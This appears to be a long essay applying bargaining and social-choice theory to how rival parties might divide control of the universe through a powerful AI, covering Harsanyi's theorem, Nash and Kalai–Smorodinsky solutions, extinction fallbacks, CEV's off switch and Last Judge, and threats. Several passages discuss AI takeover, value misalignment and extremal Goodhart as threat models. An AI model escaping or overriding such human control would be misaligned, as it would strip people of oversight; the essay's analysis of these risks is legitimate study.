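Another way to choose a future is to ask how an impartial planner would rank the possibilities. John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) showed that, under a few conditions, such a planner must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem explains why so many people expect an aggregating AI to maximise a sum, but it places almost no limit on how unequal the weights can be.

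The first requirement is that the individuals and the planner all satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if x is no worse than y, and y is no worse than z, then x is no worse than z.
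- Independence: mixing the same chance of some further prospect into two others leaves the better one better.
- Continuity: if a first prospect is better than a second and the second is better than a third, then some gamble between the first and third is better than the second, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The planner must also respect unanimity. If a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this ex-ante Pareto, because it applies before anyone knows how a gamble will turn out.

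Their explanation of the theorem translates easily to A and B. Let V(a, b) be the value the planner assigns to a future worth a to A and b to B, and set V(0, 0), the value of extinction, to zero. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads brings the future (a, b) and tails brings extinction. In the other, heads brings (a, 0) and tails brings (0, b). A's expected utility is a/2 either way, and B's is b/2, so neither of them cares which coin the planner tosses. The planner must therefore be indifferent as well, which means that

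V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b).

A is also indifferent between having (a, 0) for certain and having everything with probability a and extinction otherwise. B gets nothing in either case, so the planner must agree with A, and V(a, 0) = a·V(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to B. The result is

V(a, b) = a·V(1, 0) + b·V(0, 1).

This is a weighted sum whose weights are the values the planner places on A having everything and on B having everything. Nothing in the argument relates these two values to each other. The planner in B's deal satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions while treating a universe that belongs entirely to A as one ninth as good as one that belongs entirely to B.

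Stronger unanimity conditions narrow the range only slightly. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, distinguishes three versions. If the planner need only be indifferent whenever everyone is, the weights can be negative, meaning the planner counts A's gains as losses. If a prospect that is at least as good for everyone must be at least as good overall, the weights can be zero but not negative. The full condition above requires positive weights, but they can be as small as the planner likes.

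Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a separate Principle of Impartiality to get equal treatment. Under this principle, two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. It is Harsanyi's counterpart to symmetry, and it requires a way to judge whether one person is better off than another, which bargaining theory avoids. Harsanyi thought that anyone who satisfied his conditions would have to act as if such comparisons made sense, even without enough facts to make them objectively.

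The philosopher and economist Amartya Sen objected that the numbers in Harsanyi's sum need not measure well-being. If each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, for example, the sum favours giving two people five units of well-being each over giving one of them ten and the other none, although total well-being is the same. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend the theorem against Sen. They assume that the sum of individual utilities correctly ranks outcomes that involve no risk, and show that any observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then rank social states by a weighted variant of that sum. Even if this defence of the theorem's utilitarian reading succeeds, it doesn't settle what the weights should be.

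The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. According to *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022), Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that the theorem fails without this assumption, and later attributed the failure to what he called spurious unanimity. Suppose an untested AI will hand the whole universe to either A or B. A is 90 per cent sure that it will favour her, and B is 90 per cent sure that it will favour him. Each expects a utility of 0.9 from launching it, so both prefer this to an equal split, which is worth 0.71 to A and 0.5 to B. But they can't both be right about the odds. A planner who weighted them equally would value the launch at 1, whatever the true odds, and the split at 1.21. Unanimity is a poor guide here, and people who disagree about which AI systems are dangerous are likely to face similar situations.

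### Can a rational aggregator choose the Nash solution?

Harsanyi's planner ranks futures, while Nash's axioms select one. Peitler and Schlag ask whether, under two conditions, an arbitrator could choose the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement because she ranks it highest.

- Rationality: whatever the parties' preferences, the arbitrator's ranking of lotteries over the available options satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
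- Consistency: in every bargaining problem with a convex agreement set, the lotteries she ranks highest are exactly those whose utilities the bargaining solution selects.

No ranking meets both conditions for either solution. The proof again uses a coin toss for the whole universe. If A also has constant returns, the frontier is a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and both solutions select (0.5, 0.5). The toss gives these utilities, so by consistency the arbitrator must prefer it to either of its results. By independence, if she prefers the toss to A getting everything, she must also prefer B getting everything to A getting everything. But she also prefers the toss to B getting everything, which by the same reasoning requires the opposite preference, so she can't meet both conditions.

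This argument does not use the product of utilities, and it would defeat any efficient and symmetric solution that selects a single point here. The conflict is therefore between rational ranking and the demand for equal expected utilities.

In his companion paper, Peitler argues that we should give up the second. He thinks people like the coin toss partly for reasons that a theory of outcomes should set aside. They may value a public procedure that gives everyone a chance, but then a public toss is better for them than a secret one, and a rational arbitrator can prefer it for that reason. They may want a way to break ties, which rationality permits. Or they may fear that the arbitrator is biased. Peitler assumes it is not, but A has no assurance of that if B built the arbitrating AI.

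I think the conflict is narrower than it sounds when the set of possible agreements is convex. The Nash agreement then always maximises some weighted sum of utilities, and Peitler allows the arbitrator's ranking to differ from one bargaining problem to the next. The conflict arises only where the frontier is flat, as in the proof, because the weighted sum ranks many agreements there equally while the Nash solution picks one. A planner can break the tie by picking the same one.

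The conflict is more serious when lotteries are unavailable. Suppose the only possible agreements are worth (1, 0.1), (0.1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) to the two parties. The third has the largest product of the two values. But a coin toss between the first two would give each party an expected 0.55, so no rational planner who respects unanimity could rank (0.5, 0.5) highest. An AI that can randomise need not face this problem.

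Parties who use a bargaining solution to set the terms and a weighted sum to carry them out need to specify the split as well as the weights. Otherwise, if A and B both have constant returns and equal weights, the AI will be indifferent between splitting the universe equally and giving it all to B.

The normalised sum that Peitler and Schlag recommend, which puts every party on a scale from 0 to 1, avoids the paradox but can leave a minority with nothing. Suppose three parties have constant returns to resources, and two of them want the same thing done with those resources. The normalised sum gives the two allies everything and leaves the third party no better off than if everyone had died, whereas the Nash solution gives the third party a third of the resources. Anyone who insists that every party must gain therefore has a reason to use a bargaining solution instead.

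Peitler also shows that dropping symmetry from his axioms and adding versions of continuity and independence yields a weighted version of the normalised sum, in which the weights can be any positive numbers that add up to 1. Since A's and B's scales already run from extinction to everything, the deal that gives A a weight of 0.1 is one of these solutions. B can therefore give A 0.3 per cent and still claim that his AI is perfectly rational and better for everyone than extinction.

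### Coalitions and the core

Individual rationality requires only that no party would do better alone. But outsiders who can achieve nothing alone might achieve something together. Economists account for this with the concept of the core. An agreement is in the core if no coalition, meaning any group of parties, could leave and arrange something that all its members prefer.

Suppose two outsiders, A and C, are bargaining with B. Either alone would get nothing, but together they could build a safe AI of their own and secure 10 per cent of the universe. An offer from B of 0.3 per cent each would satisfy individual rationality but would not be in the core, because A and C could leave and take 5 per cent each. To keep them in the agreement, B has to offer them at least 10 per cent in total.

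This protection disappears if every coalition that leaves anyone out faces extinction. A and C then have nothing to divide if they leave, and the same is true of any other group, so every split of the whole universe is in the core, including the one that gives B everything.

The core can also favour the strong. Suppose B needs one partner to launch the AI safely, but either A or C will do. If an agreement gave C anything, A and B could leave and share C's portion between them. B and C could do the same if it gave A anything, so the only agreement in the core gives B everything. If any two of the three could go ahead without the third, the core would be empty, since whichever party was left out could always offer one of the other two a better deal.

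## Is a future without human values equally bad for everyone?

In the calculations so far, the fallback is worth zero to both A and B. A also gets zero if B takes the whole universe, so on this scoring she doesn't care whether everyone dies or everyone else lives on in a world where nothing serves her purposes.

Few people feel that way. Most would rather that other people survived, even in a future designed entirely by B, so they would put extinction below zero. Others would put it above zero, perhaps because they expect an AI that escaped human control to do something worthwhile with the universe. If all of A's feelings about the far future were half as strong, her scale would stay the same, because it shows only how she compares one prospect with another. The bargaining depends on where extinction falls on that scale relative to the agreements on offer.

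### Could an AI's future be worth something?

People disagree about whether an AI that took over would produce a value-free future.

*Unpicking Extinction*, a survey of opinion on the subject, lists several writers, including Robin Hanson, Richard Sutton and Hans Moravec, who have described humanity evolving into something no longer biological. It also covers effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a loose movement whose supporters want intelligence to spread through the universe and accept whatever it does there. They don't worry about a universe of unconscious machines because they expect conscious minds to win the competition for energy, though the survey finds little support for that expectation.

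Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants of *Homo sapiens* with at least comparable moral status, biological or not. Under this definition, an AI descendant with that status could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing human extinction. Two people who agree that human extinction would be terrible may therefore judge the same event very differently because they define "human" in different ways.

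Yudkowsky makes the opposing case in *Value is Fragile*. He has no objection to a civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he could never understand, and thinks a good future would look like that. But he doubts that anything without human values would bring one about. A mind with almost all of our values but no dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might want the feeling of having made a discovery or found love, and give itself that feeling without either having happened. A third, with no interest in experience, might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

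A defender of AI successors could answer that each of these minds lacks only one ingredient of a good future, so its future should still be worth most of what ours would be. That follows if the value of a future is the sum of its ingredients. Yudkowsky treats some ingredients, though not all, as if they were multiplied together, so that a future missing any one of them is worth nothing. His view is hard to apply to animals. A chimpanzee lacks much of what people value, yet few of us would call its life as worthless as a paperclip, and nobody can say in which of our ancestors value first appeared. Among creatures that feel pleasure and pain, value seems to decrease gradually, but an AI may not feel either.

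People also disagree about how much of what humans value an AI's values would leave out. One argument is that any agent that has to keep learning needs something like boredom to stop it from repeating the same actions. Yudkowsky replies that an efficient mind would explore only as long as exploring was useful, then settle on the best option it had found. He regards the human desire for novelty for its own sake as an accident of evolution. Language models learn a great deal about human values from human writing, which makes a paperclip maximiser seem a less typical AI than it once did, but a system can know what people value without pursuing it.

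Sometimes people disagree only about the odds of a good AI future. *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* describes AIs that care about sentient beings everywhere, however alien, as a thrilling prospect, but argues that we are not on track to build them. Suppose such a future is worth 0.9 on A's scale and any other AI future is worth nothing. If A thinks the chance of getting the good one is one in three, she scores the fallback at 0.3. Someone with the same values who puts the chance at one in a hundred scores it at 0.009. Better evidence about AI could bring their scores closer, but it would not change the score of someone who thinks that only human lives matter.

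### Being killed and there being no people

*Unpicking Extinction* summarises the work of the philosopher Émile Torres, who distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Almost everyone thinks the process would be terrible if it involved killing eight billion people, but they disagree much more about the state that follows.

On one view, extinction is bad only to the extent that people suffer or die early. Suppose an AI used honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and the last people died of old age 120 years later. Someone with this view would see nothing bad in that. She would be horrified if the AI killed everyone with engineered diseases instead, but for the same reasons that any massacre would horrify her.

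Other people think the absence of future generations is a further loss, and perhaps a much greater one. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone, and argued that the difference between the last two is far greater than the difference between the first two. Carl Sagan estimated that if humanity lasted another ten million years with a steady population, about 500 trillion more people could be born. On this view, even a painless and voluntary extinction would be a disaster.

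A smaller group thinks it would be better if there were no people. Most of them, including the philosopher David Benatar, still reject killing people to bring that about.

Every agreement between A and B avoids the killing, so a fallback in which an AI kills everyone should score below zero for anyone who considers that worse than being left without resources. People who mourn the loss of future generations would score it even lower. A pessimist might dread the killing but welcome what came after. A pessimist who preferred extinction to every possible agreement could veto every agreement under individual rationality.

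For people who care little about the world after their own death, the timing is crucial. If the fallback kills them tomorrow, they lose everything they care about. If humanity dies out a century from now, they lose nothing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what is at stake for people alive today if we count only their own lives. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, if it works and cures ageing. Launching it at once would then raise their life expectancy as long as the risk x of killing everyone satisfies

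(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below about 97 per cent.

Suppose a party wants only to live longer, and that without an agreement she would live another 40 years and humanity would end after her death. If the best agreement would give her 1,400 years, her fallback is worth only 0.03 on a scale from immediate death (0) to that best outcome (1). She therefore has much to gain from an agreement even though she is indifferent to extinction. If the best agreement could give her only 60 years, a figure Bostrom also considers, her fallback would be worth 0.67 and she could demand much more. Indifference to the world after her death strengthens her bargaining position only when the agreement has little else to offer her.

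Bostrom deliberately adopts this narrow perspective and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the restriction uncharacteristic of a philosopher whose earlier writing helped to found longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. Bostrom's sum also gives the same result for a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as for the certainty that 97 per cent of people die, though Parfit thought this kind of difference very important. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objects that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end.

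Samuel Scheffler gives a deeper reason to doubt that many people are indifferent. He argues that valuing something partly means wanting it to last, and that people who learned humanity was about to end would lose interest in much of what they now do. But some of those who decide may be purely selfish. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks with AI than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

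### The effect on the two solutions

Suppose A scores the fallback at 0.3 and B still scores it at zero. She now refuses anything under 9 per cent of the universe, including the one per cent that looked better than extinction before. The Nash solution now maximises

(√x − 0.3)(1 − x).

Writing s for √x and setting the derivative to zero gives 3s² − 0.6s − 1 = 0. The positive root is about 0.686, so A's share rises from 33 per cent to 47 per cent.

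The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution changes for two reasons. A's gains now start from 0.3, and B can no longer hope for the whole universe. The most he could get without pushing A below her fallback is 91 per cent. The rule therefore requires

(s − 0.3) / 0.7 = (1 − s²) / 0.91,

which gives s ≈ 0.696. A's share rises from 38 per cent to 48 per cent.

| Fallback's value to A | Fallback's value to B | Least A would accept | A's share (Nash) | A's share (Kalai–Smorodinsky) |
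|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | Nothing | 24% | 33% |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 33% | 38% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 9% | 47% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 36% | 66% | 66% |
| 0 | 0.3 | Nothing | 23% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 9% | 35% | 36% |

A does better because she will now accept a higher risk of breakdown. If she demands half and B offers a third, she can hold out until the risk reaches 32 per cent, up from 18 per cent. B's limit is still 25 per cent, so he has to give way.

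The effect doesn't depend on these particular utility functions. In *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987), William Thomson showed that when one party's fallback improves and nothing else changes, the best-known solutions give that party a higher payoff. The economist Bossert lists the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions as the ones Thomson covered. If there are only two parties, the other one gets less. If there are more, Thomson found that other parties can gain too.

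Other things being equal, whoever minds extinction least therefore gets the most. In the first row of the table, A minds it a great deal and scores it at −0.3, perhaps because she cares about future generations whether or not they share her aims. The Nash solution cuts her share to 24 per cent. Her concern for other people makes her easier to exploit. This may be a fair prediction of how the bargaining would go, but her concern is a poor reason for an arbitrator to give her less.

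### The reward for seeming not to care

If the parties report their own fallback values, each has a reason to overstate them. Suppose extinction is really worth zero to A but she claims 0.3. If B believes her, her true utility rises from 0.58 to 0.69. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studies a different kind of lie, in which two people dividing several goods can misrepresent how their utility rises as they get more. Under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, the two can settle into lies that lead to a division that a market would also produce if both started with equal incomes. This kind of lying can therefore still end in a result with some claim to be fair.

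If the parties lie about how they value the fallback, they can end up with almost any split. If B claims that extinction is worth 0.99 to him, the best A can do is claim about 0.1 and take one per cent, because a higher claim would leave no split acceptable to both. If A claims 0.9 first, B can get at most 19 per cent. Worse, if both claim 0.7, A appears to need 49 per cent of the universe and B 70 per cent. Under a rule that accepts these claims, no agreement is possible, and everyone would die even though both would have accepted almost any split.

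*Lying in negotiations* argues that no choice of bargaining solution can prevent this kind of manipulation if the solution depends only on the fallback and the parties' utilities. A party who knows the other's utility function can work out which of the other's possible bargaining partners would have obtained the best outcome, and pretend to be that partner.

An AI that extrapolated A's volition could ignore her claim that the fallback is worth 0.3 to her, just as it could ignore a false claim about her appetite for risk. Pretending not to mind extinction would then bring no reward, but anyone who truly didn't mind it would still get a larger share. The AI could also correct an honest mistake, such as a score of 0.3 that A gave only because she was too optimistic about AI successors.

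The parties may also have to agree before an AI capable of extrapolation exists, and until then they can bluff. They could avoid this by agreeing only on the procedure and letting the AI calculate the shares later. But then each side would want to shape the procedure, and a group could choose representatives who care less about extinction than its other members do. Extrapolation would not expose these representatives, because they would be sincere.

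A simpler remedy is to assign extinction a score of zero for everyone. The Nash solution would then give A a third of the universe, which is worth 0.577 to her, however she felt about extinction. Someone who truly scored extinction at 0.3 would still gain from the agreement, so the rule would violate individual rationality only for people who score extinction above 0.577. That seems acceptable in exchange for removing the incentive to lie, unless many people really do score extinction that high.

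### Another human's values as paperclips

In these calculations, A gets nothing from the part of the universe that B controls. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* explains why someone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument might have to accept this, though it may seem harsh given that B is human.

The argument begins with two value systems, each treated as a way of scoring possible worlds, that agree about ordinary cases. A very powerful AI searches a vast range of worlds, far beyond the ordinary cases, and picks the one that scores highest on the first system. The two systems may not agree at all about such unusual worlds, and if they don't, the second would score the chosen world no better than one picked at random. People who work on AI risk call this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. They usually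 apply it to a human and an AI with slightly wrong goals, but the reasoning doesn't require either of the two to be a machine.

People's values differ in ways that could matter at the scale of the universe. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a universe that repeated the best experience forever, which Yudkowsky regards as the loss of everything worthwhile. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want to eliminate suffering. They have a lot in common in everyday life, but a classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss and a negative utilitarian might prefer to leave it empty. Egoists' goals diverge even sooner, since each egoist wants good things for themselves.

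Reflection may not make people's values converge either. Failed predictions can correct a false belief about the world, but Yudkowsky thinks nothing similar corrects a mind's goals, so he expects an AI that reflects on its values to end up with alien ones. Carlsmith points out that people also have confused and conflicting values, and that they too might settle on different ones depending on where they started.

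If this is right, A has no reason to prefer B's victory to an AI takeover, except that the takeover would kill people. She can still gain from an agreement that gives her a share of her own, but only if the AI gets her values exactly right. If it makes a small mistake and optimises her third of the universe for something she would hardly recognise, her utility is zero instead of the calculated 0.577. An agreement to pursue one compromise goal could be worse still, since a goal slightly wrong for everyone might produce a universe that nobody valued. That would be no better for anyone than a paperclip maximiser, except that they might survive.

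Defenders of human values often reply that people's values would converge if they knew more and thought longer. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. CEV doesn't need full convergence, but it would leave most of the universe's future undecided if people's extrapolated wishes agreed on very little.

A better reply is that, by the same argument, A could not trust even herself with the universe next year. A person's values change a little when she reads a book or falls in love, and according to the argument, such small differences are enough to make a future worthless. Carlsmith points out this consequence but doesn't endorse it. He thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips, and that several steps of the argument are open to doubt. One step is the assumption that whoever wins will optimise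 extremely hard for a single precise goal. Someone whose main wants were already satisfied might leave plenty of room for other people.

Carlsmith also suggests that much of the trouble comes from imagining any one agent with absolute power. Human societies have never depended on everybody having the same values. They rely partly on checks and balances, which limit any one person's power. This supports dividing control, but A also needs enough power of her own to protect what she values. A universe shared between staple maximisers and drawing-pin maximisers would be no better for her than one full of paperclips.

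Another objection, from a commenter on the essay, is that if powerful strangers with different values made the world worse for us, ordinary population growth would too, and each of us should prefer a world of 800 million people to one of eight billion. Few people would. The example is persuasive about living alongside strangers, who trade and cooperate with us and cannot do whatever they like, but it is less persuasive about giving one of them control of the universe.

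A doesn't have to decide whether B's values are exactly as empty as paperclips. What she needs is a comparison between B and the AI. Suppose that each galaxy B controls is worth a fraction k of a galaxy of her own, and that each galaxy in the hands of the AI is worth a fraction m. With a share x, her utility is √(x + k(1 − x)), and her fallback is √m. If k is below m, she gains from the agreement only when

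x > (m − k) / (1 − k).

With k = 0 and m = 0.09, her minimum share is 9 per cent, as before. If B's projects are worth 0.05 to her, the minimum falls to about 4 per cent. Once k exceeds m, she would rather everything went to B than to the AI, and individual rationality no longer guarantees her any share. Sympathy for B also reduces her share under the Nash solution. If extinction is worth nothing to either of them and k is 0.09, her share falls from a third of the universe to 27 per cent.

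## Would refusing an agreement really lead to extinction?

B offers A 0.3 per cent of the universe and argues that she should accept because everyone will die if she refuses. If refusing only returned the world to how it was before the offer, A could turn the deal down and ask for more. Before she answers, she needs to know what could happen if she refuses and how likely each outcome is.

### The off switch and the Last Judge

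In the essay that introduced CEV, a refusal does not cause extinction. Yudkowsky lets the programmers stop a running AI, but he forbids them to keep adjusting it until they like the results, because that would amount to taking over the world. They can shut it down themselves, hold a team vote, or leave the decision to someone he calls the Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the future the AI expects to bring about and answers yes or no. Until the programmers set the AI irrevocably in motion, a no would leave humanity "no worse off than before".

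If people's extrapolated wishes turn out not to fit together, Yudkowsky wants the AI to fail visibly, by suspending itself or calling a programmer, rather than force an answer. A failure to agree would therefore also end in a shutdown.

The Last Judge is partly a safeguard against unfair outcomes. Yudkowsky concedes that if 80 per cent of people remained selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He won't write a bill of rights into the AI to prevent this, because he expects he would get some of the rights wrong. The minority's main protection is therefore the judge's off switch. But the programmers hold the switch or appoint the person who does. If B built the AI, A can only hope that B's judge would object on her behalf.

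People who are no worse off than before may also still be in danger. The same essay describes the Earth of 2004 as due to vanish under tiny smiley faces at some unknown date, because there were many careless developers and growing computing power kept making their work easier. A refusal returns everyone to the present world and its risks, including the risk that somebody less careful launches an AI first.

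A judge might also refuse for bad reasons. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A mistaken refusal would cause little more than a delay if people could safely try again, but humanity would lose everything if the AI was its last chance.

### How likely must extinction be before A should accept?

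Suppose that if A refuses, everyone dies with probability p. Otherwise the parties talk again and reach the Nash split, which gives A a third of the universe and a utility of 0.577. Her fallback is then a gamble worth

(1 − p) · 0.577

and she should refuse any share worth less to her than that. Since her utility is the square root of her share, the smallest share she should accept is (1 − p)²/3.

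| Risk of extinction if A refuses | A's fallback | Smallest share A should accept | Largest share B should concede to avoid a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.577 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10% | 0.520 | 27.0% | 40.0% |
| 25% | 0.433 | 18.8% | 50.0% |
| 50% | 0.289 | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| 75% | 0.144 | 2.1% | 83.3% |
| 90% | 0.058 | 0.33% | 93.3% |

At a 10 per cent risk, A should refuse anything under 27 per cent of the universe. An offer of 1 per cent becomes acceptable at a risk of about 83 per cent. B's deal, which is worth 0.056 to her, becomes acceptable only when the risk exceeds about 90.4 per cent.

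The last column shows that B has just as much reason to fear a refusal. At a 10 per cent risk, he would do better to let A have up to 40 per cent than to have her refuse. The Nash solution calculated from this new fallback still gives A a third, because the fallback has moved in a straight line towards the Nash agreement and each party's gain from that agreement has shrunk in the same proportion. If both expect A to get a third later, they can consistently settle on a third for her now.

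All of this assumes that the renewed talks would be fair. If B simply repeated his offer, A would have run the risk for nothing. Suppose instead that the new talks are fair with probability q, and that otherwise B repeats his offer and A gives in. Refusing is then worth

(1 − p) · (0.577q + 0.056(1 − q)).

If the risk of extinction, p, is 10 per cent, refusing is better than accepting when q is above about 1.2 per cent. At a 50 per cent risk, q has to be above 11 per cent, and at 80 per cent, above 43 per cent. B's offer is so poor that a small chance of something fair makes up for a moderate risk of extinction, at least by A's own preferences.

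If A keeps refusing until B relents, however, the risk accumulates. Suppose each refusal carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and B then relents one time in five. The chance that everyone dies before they agree is about 36 per cent, yet A's expected utility is 0.37, far more than B's deal would give her. Judged by her own preferences, A does better to keep refusing, even though this exposes everyone else to a terrible risk.

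Yudkowsky sets a limit of this kind on the programmers. If their first way of extrapolating people's wishes gives an unacceptable result, he would allow them perhaps three tries in all. Picking one of three results gives them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). He thinks even one failure should make them rethink their whole strategy before trying again, and he calls programmers who need more than three tries incompetent. He worries that they would keep trying until they got a result that suited them. But the limit would also reduce the danger from refusing, since three tries allow only two refusals. If each refusal carried a 10 per cent risk, the total risk would be at most 19 per cent.

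The model leaves out the chance that the AI fails after an agreement. If that chance is the same now and later, it cancels out. But suppose an AI launched today would kill everyone with a probability of 30 per cent, further testing would reduce this to 10 per cent, and waiting carries a 10 per cent risk of its own. Waiting for the Nash split is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.577, or about 0.47, to A, so she should insist on at least 45 per cent of the universe before agreeing to launch today. By the same reasoning, B should insist on at least 77 per cent. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so both are better off waiting.

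In the model, a future in which humanity survives but never builds such an AI is also worth nothing to A. If she values that future at 0.1, she is better off refusing B's deal whenever the risk of extinction is below 44 per cent, even if the talks never resume.

A and B may also disagree about p. B gains if A believes it is high, so he has a motive to exaggerate it, just as he had a motive to claim that he hardly minded extinction. A's decision should depend on how much refusing would add to the danger. A 50 per cent chance that AI will eventually kill everyone gives her no reason to accept B's terms if accepting would leave it at 50 per cent.

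### If A can make a counter-offer

The assumption that renewed talks would be fair is less arbitrary if A can respond to B's offer with a counteroffer. Patient people who take turns making offers end up close to the Nash solution. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) found that this also holds when the pressure to settle comes from a small risk that a refusal will end the talks for good.

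The breakdown model is easy to apply to A and B. Let c be the chance that the talks survive a refusal, so that c = 1 − p, and let extinction follow if they don't. When it is A's turn, she asks for a share x, and when it is B's turn, he offers her y. Each party offers the other just enough to make accepting as good as refusing and waiting for the next turn:

√y = c√x and 1 − x = c(1 − y).

Solving these equations gives

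y = c² / (1 + c + c²).

If each refusal carries a 10 per cent risk, B has to offer 29.9 per cent, and A would ask for 36.9 per cent if it were her turn. As the risk falls towards zero, both figures approach a third. At a 50 per cent risk, B needs to offer only 14 per cent. He can get A to accept 0.3 per cent only if each refusal carries a risk of about 94 per cent, because the first offer is then in effect final.

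B does much better if A never gets to make an offer. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) note in their survey, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, that models in which only one party makes offers give that party all the bargaining power. The prediction also becomes weaker with more than two parties. They describe an example by Avner Shaked in which three patient parties take turns proposing how to divide a cake, and any division can be an equilibrium.

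### Breakdown and outside options

The survey distinguishes several ways people can fail to agree. In a breakdown, an event that nobody chose, such as a rival's disastrous launch, interrupts the talks. A party may also leave to take its outside option, the best alternative available elsewhere. Or the talks may go on forever.

A breakdown and an outside option affect the terms differently, even when they are worth the same. Suppose A would get a utility of 0.3 if some outside event ended the talks. As before, the Nash solution then gives her 47 per cent of the universe instead of 33. Now suppose she would get 0.3 only by choosing to leave. B has no reason to believe she would leave for 0.3 when she can stay and get a utility of 0.577, so her share remains 33 per cent.

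If the outside option were worth 0.7 to A, she would take it rather than accept a third. B would have to offer her 49 per cent to match it, but no more. Treating the same 0.7 as a breakdown payoff would give her 73 per cent. If A and B could both do better elsewhere than at the Nash split, they would not agree.

Extinction looks more like a breakdown than an outside option. Nobody would leave a negotiation in order to die, so neither party can credibly threaten to. But an accident could cause extinction while the parties argue, so it can be right to set both fallbacks to zero when working out the Nash terms, even if the risk from any one refusal is small. B argues as if A would get that zero every time she refused. In a model of breakdown, her choice depends on the probability of breakdown after a refusal, and most refusals may lead only to another offer.

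Parties usually face both delay and the danger of a breakdown. If λ is the yearly rate at which breakdowns occur and r is the yearly rate at which a party discounts the future, then according to the survey, the party's bargaining weight is proportional to 1/(λ + r), provided that the parties can answer each other's offers quickly. Suppose A discounts the future at 1 per cent a year and B at 4 per cent, and that extinction and endless talks are both worth nothing. If the breakdown rate is 1 per cent a year, A's patience gives her 71 per cent of the bargaining weight and 56 per cent of the universe. A higher breakdown rate gives both parties more reason to settle quickly, so patience matters much less when the danger is great. At 20 per cent a year, A's weight drops to 53 per cent and her share to 36 per cent.

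Endless talks can still have some value, though. In a strike, each side's fallback includes what it lives on until the strike ends. Similarly, someone who lives comfortably in the present world can tolerate continued negotiation about the far future, as long as the danger is low.

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the strategic theory's prediction that an outside option has no effect unless someone would really take it. Economists had often used the outside option as the fallback in the Nash product. The strategic prediction performed well against this conventional one.

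Later experiments supported the theory less. In *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Munighan (1993) varied the outside options, the cost of delay, the chance that the game would end and who moved first. Their results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and the bargaining was often inefficient. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Differences in the predictions were still associated with differences in behaviour.

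Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, had their subjects earn their fallback payoffs. About a quarter of the time, one person's fallback was worth more than half of what the two were dividing, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no agreement. The subjects still responded less to their bargaining position than theory predicts.

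These games had small stakes, and nobody knows whether people would behave the same way if everyone's life were at risk. But if they did, B could not count on A to accept 0.3 per cent just because she had no better alternative, and his life would also depend on her answer.

### Threats that determine the fallback

In the bargaining described so far, neither party can choose what happens if talks fail. Nash's original paper excluded threats, but his *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to include them. Each party first commits to what it will do if they do not agree, then makes a single demand. If the demands are compatible, each party gets what it asked for. If not, both carry out their threats.

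The demands alone would do little to determine the split. If B has irrevocably demanded 99.7 per cent, A's best response is to ask for the remaining 0.3, but if A has irrevocably demanded a third, B's best response is to ask for two thirds. Nash solved this by assuming that the parties are slightly unsure how much there is to divide. Each then has to weigh asking for a little more against the risk that the two demands are incompatible. As this uncertainty shrinks, any equilibrium in which they have a chance of agreeing approaches the Nash solution.

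The threats therefore matter because they determine the fallback from which the Nash solution measures everyone's gains. Suppose that if talks failed peacefully, A and B would each have a utility of 0.3. With that fallback, A would get 35 per cent of the universe in an agreement. Suppose instead that B commits to an attack if talks fail, which would leave A with nothing and reduce B's own utility to 0.2. Because the attack would hurt A more than B, the threat shifts the agreement in B's favour, and A's share drops to 27 per cent.

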